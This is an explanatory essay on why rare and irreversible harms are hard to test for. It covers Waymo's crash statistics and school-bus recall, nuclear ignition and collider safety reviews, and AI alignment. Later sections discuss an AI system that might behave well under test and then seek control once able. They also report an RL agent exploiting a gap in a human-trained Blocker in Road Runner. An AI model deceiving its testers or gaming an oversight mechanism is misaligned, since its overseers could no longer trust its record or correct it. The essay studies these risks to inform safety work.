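On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and her injuries were minor. According to Waymo's account, quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and in Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. One could argue that a careful driver would have passed a school more slowly at that time of day, and people may never agree on whether the car behaved acceptably.

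In a crash record, this is one crash with an injured pedestrian. We can check whether the cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets without deciding who was right in each case, and luck mostly averages out over many miles. Deaths and serious injuries are also hard to overlook.

The record of real use shows nothing until people have been hurt, and its results come only after the company has released the system. Even then, the total number of injuries doesn't show which behaviour the developers should change.

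### The rule of three

If harmful events happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). A tester who wants to show that the rate is below r needs enough miles that a clean record would be unlikely if the rate were r or higher. With the usual limit of 5%, this gives

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/r.

Under the rule of three, a tester who has recorded n miles without a harmful event can say with 95% confidence that the rate of such events is below 3/n per mile.

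Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

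A single death makes the required distance much longer. The same calculation for a record with a few deaths gives these results:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A large commercial fleet can cover these distances, though a small test fleet cannot. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles without a human driver between the end of March and the end of June 2026.

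### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a human driver. A common target for aircraft software whose failure could destroy the plane is less than one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, one copy of the software would have to run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without failing to show that it meets this target. A fleet of 4,000, roughly the size of Waymo's, would still need more than 85 years of continuous operation.

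Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing cannot establish such low failure rates. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA also considered combining several less reliable programs and multiplying their failure rates to get a lower one. This works only if the programs fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment had called into question. Butler and Finelli argued that showing independence at such low failure rates would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

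Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini looked at how much a clean record should raise a tester's confidence, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If all failure rates seem equally plausible at first, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, and about a one in a million chance of surviving a billion. Someone with other good evidence, such as a mathematical proof about the software, can start out more confident, but testing then adds little to that confidence.

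The aircraft target is about 270 times as strict as the standard set by human drivers. Their rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3.7 million hours, assuming an average speed of 25 mph. This lower standard is why a record of real use can provide useful evidence about cars.

### Waymo's crash record

On its safety page, Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers over 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The cars drove those miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and counts them regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas.

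The counts in the table are derived from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The approximate 95% intervals were calculated here from those counts, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
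| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The reduction varies a lot with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with 93 expected, and cyclists in 9, compared with 65. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The totals don't show how often the Waymo car was in front, or whether it had braked unnecessarily.

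NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate in its benchmark. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments, for which no estimate exists, or for serious injuries. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crashes are more frequent in dense areas.

Another possible mistake is to compare a count of crashed vehicles with a count of crashes. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its cars that crashes, so the second figure is the right kind of benchmark. Using the first would inflate Waymo's relative crash rate by a factor of about 1.8.

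Waymo's method has passed peer review. Kusano and colleagues (2025) used it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* to analyze the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary of that paper reports 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 82% fewer with injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The distance has grown almost fivefold since then, and the results have stayed similar.

### Is the comparison fair?

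Most of this research comes from Waymo itself. The company publishes its mileage and crash lists, so others can repeat the calculations, but they can't easily check the mileage. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, uses insurance claims instead. Over 25 million miles, it found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent car models.

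One objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since some drivers are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on current traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. This is a fair answer for judging whether robotaxis reduce injuries, but it doesn't establish whether they drive as well as a good driver.

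Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, so there is nobody inside to get hurt. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

The correction for unreported crashes matters more. Without it, the number of injury crashes expected from human drivers falls from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%, which is still large. The corrected benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for there to be no reduction.

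The choice of outcomes could also favour the company. In June 2025, Waymo changed the page to focus on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). This is reasonable, because people report minor crashes very inconsistently, and the data on less serious outcomes can still be downloaded. The figure for serious injuries depends on police reports, which Waymo uses to classify these crashes. It marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, and with only three crashes in the category, a few such cases could change the result noticeably.

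The record is also limited by where the cars drive. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticised the data for covering only city roads that the company has mapped in advance. This does not make the comparison unfair, because Waymo's benchmark is restricted to similar streets, but it limits what one can conclude about other roads. The five cities also have hardly any snow, so the data offer little evidence about driving in it.

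### Deaths

Waymo does not compare deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths. At the national rate, one would expect only about three deaths over this distance. The national rate is also a poor benchmark, because it includes motorways and country roads, where people drive much faster than in central San Francisco.

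The three crashes in the most serious category include any deaths that Waymo classified from police reports. Severe harm was therefore rare overall, but three cases are too few to tell how deaths in particular compare.

To get an earlier estimate, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but it depends on the simulator. It also covers only crashes that people caused, not new kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

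### Updates, new cities and other roads

The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but a driverless car changes whenever its developer updates the software. Waymo combines all its software versions in one record. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total and that researchers often combine several manufacturers' versions of a safety feature, such as automatic emergency braking. Combining versions is reasonable for estimating the overall effect on injuries so far. But predicting that the next version will be equally safe requires assuming that the update has not introduced a serious fault.

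Anyone who rejects this assumption has to restart the count after each update. At 51 million miles every three months, three months of driving could be enough to show that a version causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers. If it had no such crash, the upper limit would be 3/51 ≈ 0.06 per million miles, compared with a human rate of 0.21. If it had no deaths over the same distance, the upper limit would be about 5.9 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate. The company would probably replace the version before it had driven far enough to show a lower death rate.

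Moving to a new city changes the driving conditions even if the software stays the same. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco and its surroundings account for 30% of Waymo's miles, but for more than half of the crashes expected from human drivers over the same miles. The overall 82% reduction in crashes therefore depends heavily on that area, where the reduction is 90%. In Los Angeles it is 65%.

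In 2026, Waymo opened its service to everyone in Houston and Dallas, prepared driverless operations in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and began testing a new vehicle model with a specialist on board. None of these cities is in the safety comparison yet. The benchmark also changes. Waymo's figures up to March 2026 put the human injury rate in San Francisco at 7.25 instead of 6.71. A shift in where the cars drive may explain the difference, but Waymo gives no reason.

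The cars also started using roads that the comparison excludes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had made changes, but on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software, and began resuming motorway trips on 25 June. Driving hundreds of millions of miles on city streets could not have revealed this problem. Another recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerned cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

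### Stopped school buses

A system can also behave dangerously on ordinary city streets without the defect showing up in its crash record. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In late 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, in broad use from mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what others would do. As a result, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on.

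Waymo says its own monitoring identified the first known event, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on. A school bus incident in Atlanta on the same day reached the news, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason the agency opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while examining an increase in such events. The company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

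Much of the public evidence came from cameras on school buses in Austin. The school district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars and sent the list to NHTSA. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of the violations happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about software updates. Some of the cars in those five cases may not have received the update yet. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* describes one case in which a student was still in the road when the car passed.

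On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which listed 12 police citations and no collisions. Waymo had already updated the cars, so the recall required no further work on them. The corrected software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus.

The violations continued after the software update. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports 22 recorded incidents up to 19 December, seven with children visible in the video. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen by late January, including at least four since the update. Schools in Atlanta had counted nine since May 2025, but that total doesn't show whether any happened before the August release.

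At least one of the later violations had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. The November correction changed the car's priorities, but it could not prevent the assistant's error.

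Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's chief safety officer said that the company was confident its cars behaved better around school buses than people do, and that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. At that rate, human drivers would commit about 5,000 violations in five months of a ten-month school year, compared with about 24 for Waymo. Waymo's cars would have done better than people only if they made up more than about 0.5% of the traffic that met stopped school buses. Neither side has given that share in these exchanges.

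On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had solved the problem. The agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March.

The rule of three can turn this absence of citations into a rough upper limit on the violation rate. Waymo has said that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country. If there were 2,000 encounters a week over 20 school weeks, and every violation led to a citation, the rate would be below about one in 13,000 encounters. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone sees or records it, and not every school bus has a camera.

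None of the known violations caused a collision, so they don't appear in the crash comparison. Waymo told *The Independent* that its cars injured pedestrians in far fewer crashes than human drivers did. That can be true even if the same cars have a defect that might one day kill a child. The cameras revealed the defect sooner than crash data would have, because a single action could be checked against a clear written rule without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

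### Robots without a benchmark

Few other machines have a record like this. Cars have an accepted unit of use, the mile, and police have collected data on human crashes for decades. A general-purpose robot might fold laundry in the morning and carry hot soup in the evening, so the risk can vary greatly from one hour or task to the next. No maker of household robots appears to have published anything comparable to Waymo's data.

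The research records described earlier are much smaller. *RoboArena* includes 4,284 runs of real robot arms. Even if none had caused harm, the rule of three would show only that harm occurs in fewer than about one run in 1,400. A household robot that did 50 tasks a day could still cause harm about once a month. The 52,598 runs behind Chen's robot judge would lower that limit to about once a year, but they come from many robots and control programs, so they are weak evidence about any particular robot or program.

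A human benchmark is also hard to find. US employers record work injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which could provide a rough comparison for a warehouse robot. Hospitals treat people who scald themselves or fall at home, but nobody records how many hours they had spent cooking or cleaning. No reliable figures exist for how often people break a glass or leave a floor wet.

With enough robots in use, the main difficulty would be finding out about harm rather than completing enough tasks. If 10,000 robots each did 50 tasks a day, they would complete 500,000 a day. Less than a day without harm would be enough to show a harm rate below one in 100,000 tasks, provided that someone noticed and reported all the harm. Owners would probably report a fire, but many would just sweep up a broken glass. A company that counted every task without a complaint as harmless would therefore greatly underestimate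 the rate of harm.

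## Why can trial and error not test for irreversible harm?

Trial and error works when people can learn from a failure and try again. It can't test for the worst irreversible harms because a failed trial would cause the harm and might leave nobody able to learn from it. People have to decide in advance by calculation and argument, usually without an oracle to check the calculation.

### What trial and error needs

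Trial and error works only if enough people survive an error to learn from it, somebody notices it, they trace it to its cause, and they correct the cause before the error happens again. All four conditions are normally met when a robot crushes an apple in a laboratory. The last can fail even when nobody gets hurt, as it did when Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software correction.

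The table applies the conditions to three kinds of irreversible harm.

| Condition | One death | Loss of a species | Self-spreading release |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive the error | Everyone except the victim | Usually | Depends on how deadly the organism is |
| Somebody notices it | Usually within hours | Often years too late | Perhaps only after it has spread |
| Somebody traces the cause | Often, if recordings exist | Difficult, because several causes may act together | Difficult once it is in many places |
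| People correct it before it recurs | Possible for the next person | Too late for this species, possible for others | Correcting the cause does not stop the spread |

Suppose that weeding robots on many farms mistake a rare orchid for a weed. Each robot removes only a few plants, and a goal check records every removal as a success. By the time a botanist finds that the orchid is gone, correcting the software can protect other plants but can't bring the orchid back. A seed bank could make the loss reversible, but only if someone stored the seeds before knowing that the robots were a danger.

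A single error can cause harm that keeps growing if it releases something that spreads by itself. If a modified fungus escapes from a robotic laboratory through a badly sealed filter, engineers can replace the filter the same day, but the fungus outside will continue to grow. If the infected area doubles every week, it will be about 1,000 times as large after ten weeks.

A death is irreversible for the victim, but other people can still learn from it. Developers could study the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg and change their own cars. Once a fleet has driven enough miles, they can also estimate how safe it is from its record of deaths. This does not make deaths an acceptable way to test a car, especially since pedestrians have not agreed to take part. But a disaster that killed everyone, or destroyed the institutions that investigate disasters, would also remove the chance to learn from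 it.

### Questions that science can't answer

Even a survivable experiment can be too large to carry out. The physicist Alvin Weinberg introduced the term "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) for questions of fact that people can ask in scientific terms but science cannot answer.

Weinberg's main example is the effect of very low doses of radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that regulators then considered acceptable for people, should raise the rate by 0.15/30, or half a per cent. Weinberg reported that detecting this increase directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, and 195 million at 60%.

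The experiment needs so many mice because mutations also occur by chance. With N mice, the extra mutations increase in proportion to N, while the random variation in the count increases only with the square root of N. Detecting an effect half as large therefore takes four times as many mice. Weinberg's figures roughly fit this rule. He noted that a dose about 30 times as high would need about 10 million mice, and 8 billion divided by 30² is about 9 million.

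Scientists can extrapolate from high doses, but the answer depends on the shape of the dose-response curve. Weinberg mentions indirect evidence that the effect of X-rays at low doses increases with the square of the dose. If the whole curve had that shape, the increase at 150 millirems would be (0.15/30)², or 0.0025%, 200 times smaller than the 0.5% given by a linear curve.

His second example is closer to the problem of irreversible harm. Engineers had estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at about one in 10 million per reactor per year by combining the failure rates of individual parts. To check this directly, someone would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and even then would expect only about one accident. The estimate is also suspect because nobody can prove that it includes every way a reactor can fail.

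Some of these questions become answerable with enough money and time, as injury rates did with Waymo's mileage. But more money does not help if the experiment itself would cause the harm people want to avoid.

### Could a nuclear bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could heat the air enough to start a fusion reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Nobody could safely test this by setting off a bomb. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, one reaction was that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that risk.

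*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how physicists dealt with the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the bomb would not produce the necessary temperature or pressure. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not completely rule out ignition when they tested the bomb in July 1945.

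The detailed calculation came a year later in a classified report, LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It uses the fact that the reaction can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts of energy. The fragments share this energy with other nuclei and with electrons, and the electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes.

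The three physicists divided the rate of loss by the rate of production and called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they hit each other, which exaggerates the danger. The safety factor remained above 1, although it shrank at high temperatures. They nevertheless recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

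Part of that support came from an experiment in the early 1950s, when researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used an accelerator to fire nitrogen nuclei at one another and measured how often they fused. Fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. The researchers could test this without risking igniting the atmosphere because the uncertain part of the calculation concerned individual nuclei.

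The successful test in 1945 was weaker evidence about later bombs. It released about as much energy as 20 kilotons of TNT, while the largest Soviet bomb, in 1961, released 50 megatons, or 2,500 times as much. The calculation also left out some possible reactions. Wiescher and Langanke note that it did not include neutrons from the bomb, which turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

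Los Alamos made a more serious mistake with the Castle Bravo bomb, which it tested in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The designers knew that a great deal was at stake, but they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

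Particle colliders raised similar fears. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined three of them before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory went into full operation. The fears were that the collider might create a black hole, trigger a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light, or produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could, in the worst case, convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind.

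A strangelet could be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in large amounts, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do damage, the collider could make such lumps, and the lumps were negatively charged. Jaffe and colleagues considered each of these conditions unlikely.

They also looked for trials that had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly hit the Moon. Over 5 billion years, iron nuclei have collided on its surface about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an earlier accelerator, and the Moon still exists. RHIC's planned programme involved only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei.

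This comparison is convincing only if the two kinds of collision are similar enough. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so anything the collision produces moves fast and is less likely to react with its surroundings. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave their products moving slowly. If strangelets formed only in gold collisions, only at RHIC's energy or above, and only at rest, the Moon's survival would provide no useful limit.

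Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999) tried to close this gap in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* They considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in stars and make them explode, so the observed number of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. They put the risk below two in a billion per year of RHIC's operation and called the experiments safe "beyond reasonable doubt". But this limit also does not cover a strangelet that would decay before reaching a star yet last long enough to do damage on Earth.

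Jaffe and colleagues replied that no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily bad assumptions about physics. They relied mainly on established theory and pointed out that dangerous strangelets are no more likely just because an assumption defeats the evidence from cosmic rays. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a gap in the evidence as proof of danger, but theory can change. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined assumptions that Frank Wilczek, one of the reviewers, had made about why such accelerators could not make black holes.

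The argument from survival had another flaw. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only live on a planet that has survived, so even if such disasters were common, every remaining observer would find none in their own planet's past. They corrected for this by considering when planets form. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. By then, RHIC had already been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument.

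*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) used natural trials again for the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. It calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth, and about 10³¹ across the visible universe. Distant stars are better evidence than the Earth about black holes and strangelets, because people could survive the loss of a distant star and observe it. They could not observe a change in empty space this way, because it would reach them as fast as the light that showed it.

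### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation and everything behind it are sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the total probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first term covers a disaster that happens even though the argument is sound. The second covers a disaster that happens when the argument is flawed. Suppose that a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that the disaster would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if so. Then

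P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001,

or about one in a million. That is 1,000 times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the second term.

A smaller calculated risk would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at Oxford, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster involving black holes at the LHC. If that number replaced one in a billion in the example, the total would still be one in a million.

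The 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Physics may be more reliable, but the 1999 argument about strangelets had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

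The other figure is much harder to defend, because nobody knows how likely a disaster is if the argument is flawed. If that probability were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be only about two in a billion. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions a safety claim depends on than for measuring the risk. Ord and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and they used the formula to work out what people would have to believe to accept the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought a figure that low needed its own supporting argument.

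Uncertainty could just as well lower a calculated risk of 50% as raise it, but a risk of one in a billion can hardly go down, so nearly any error that matters will raise it. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil, because no argument is certain. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way a pencil could destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so as dropping it.

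People can also reduce the second term by finding another independent argument. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total in the example falls to about two in a billion. The LHC's defenders did something similar for black holes. They argued that black holes would evaporate at once. They also argued that any that did not evaporate would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, so people could tell from old stars whether they were dangerous. Their third argument was that the survival of dense stars ruled out black holes that could quickly consume the Earth. But arguments that rely on the same theory can fail together, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did.

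### The first critical try in AI

Nobody has a calculation for advanced AI comparable to those for the bomb or the colliders. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials. People have to work with imprecise expert judgements in such cases, and some experts give probabilities for an AI disaster that are "very far from tiny". The main disagreement is therefore about whether people can learn enough from less dangerous systems.

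In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued that developers probably won't learn enough in time to align AI systems, which means making them pursue goals that are acceptable to people. If developers failed to align a system powerful enough to kill everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. He calls the first attempt to align such a system the "first critical try". He thinks people could solve the problem if they had unlimited retries.

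Yudkowsky accepts that developers can gather information from weaker systems, but argues that some problems may appear only when a system becomes dangerous. A system that cannot overpower people gains little by trying, so it may cooperate whatever its goals are. Once it could succeed, the same goals could lead it to behave very differently. A system might also deliberately behave well during tests, which would make a clean record misleading.

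In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can still learn from earlier experiments and failures. He expects AI systems to become more capable gradually, with continued training along the way, so developers would not have to leap from weak systems to powerful ones. He also thinks researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes a similar point by Sam Marks, who suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct them.

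In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example of a difficult task that people got right the first time, by practising in situations that were less dangerous but similar enough to the real one. He considers the central worry about AI to be that such practice may not be possible. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* relies on such practice being possible for early advanced systems. It proposes making safeguards a top priority so that developers can notice and correct a misaligned system, even after deploying it.

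Both sides therefore have to assume something about how similar small and large failures are. Christiano assumes that dangerous behaviour has recognisable earlier forms and that a correction that works on one system will still be useful for the next. Yudkowsky assumes that the opportunity to take control changes the situation so much that earlier good behaviour is poor evidence of later behaviour. Weinberg's mouse example involves the same problem in the opposite direction, since extrapolating from high doses to low ones gives very different answers depending on the dose-response curve assumed.

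Gradual change does not guarantee a warning before failure. Engineers can load a bridge one tonne at a time, but whether it sags before it breaks depends on the material. People may also fail to respond to warnings. Christiano himself expects that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so small failures may not force them to solve it in time.

Researchers can test part of the disagreement. Ord and colleagues suggest checking an estimate of a rare disaster against smaller, more common disasters that the same theory predicts. AI developers could use failures in one system to predict what will go wrong in the next, more capable one, and record the prediction before testing it. If such predictions often failed between two weak systems, developers would have little reason to trust them for a dangerous one. If they usually succeeded, Christiano's position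 would be stronger, but Yudkowsky could still object that none of the systems had had a real opportunity to take control.

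## Can a system avoid irreversible actions that it has never tried?

A system can avoid an irreversible action that it has never tried if it can learn of the danger another way, such as from a person, a similar but less harmful action, or a limit that an engineer specified. This matters most for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. The agent normally learns that an action is bad by taking it.

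### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show why an agent cannot solve this problem alone. The agent has two actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell which is which before it chooses. The paper calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

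Most theories of learning avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any error. Some measure only how well the agent does in the situation it has already reached, so an agent that has chosen Hell counts as successful because all its remaining actions are equally bad. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), some earlier methods that use no outside help assume that the agent starts out knowing a safe way to behave, regularly returns to its starting state and can observe how unsafe its actions are.

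Even a small risk adds up over many actions. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) point out in *REVERSAL-BENCH* that if each action has a chance ε of leading to a state with no way back, the chance of avoiding all such states over t actions is (1 − ε)^t. If ε is one in 10,000, that chance is 37% after 10,000 actions and less than 1% after 50,000.

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. They assume that what the agent learns in one situation roughly applies to similar ones. They prove that the agent can then do almost as well as the mentor on average, while asking for help less and less often.

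The guarantee is weak for complicated surroundings. If describing a situation takes n numbers, halving the guaranteed average gap between agent and mentor requires running the agent 2^(2n+2) times as long. That is 16 times as long for one number and about 4 million times for ten, and a camera image contains far more than ten. This is a worst-case bound, so an agent may learn much faster in practice.

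### A person who blocks dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person review the situation and the agent's chosen action at each step, before the action took effect. If the action looked catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty, so the agent could learn from the attempt without causing the harm. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's recorded decisions. After about four and a half hours, the Blocker permanently replaced the person.

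*Trial without Error* tested oversight of agents in three Atari games and counted certain events as catastrophes, such as losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, and the death rate in *Road Runner* fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

*Road Runner* was harder partly because the agent could earn more points by dying and repeating the first level. An early Blocker prevented most deaths for 16 million frames. Then the agent found a way to die in the top right corner of the screen, which looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

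The Blocker also has to stay in place. Agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not prevented from taking them never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, the researchers traced this to forgetting. An agent that had learned to avoid the danger rarely encountered it again, and further training gradually erased what it had learned.

The method takes a lot of human time:

time = seconds per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × attempts needed.

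For *Pong*, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. A trained agent attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would have taken about 111 days, so a safer agent makes the Blocker harder to train.

Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment by blocking an action. Blocking doesn't help with harm that nobody can foresee, such as a bolt working loose months later.

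### Learning from the order of events

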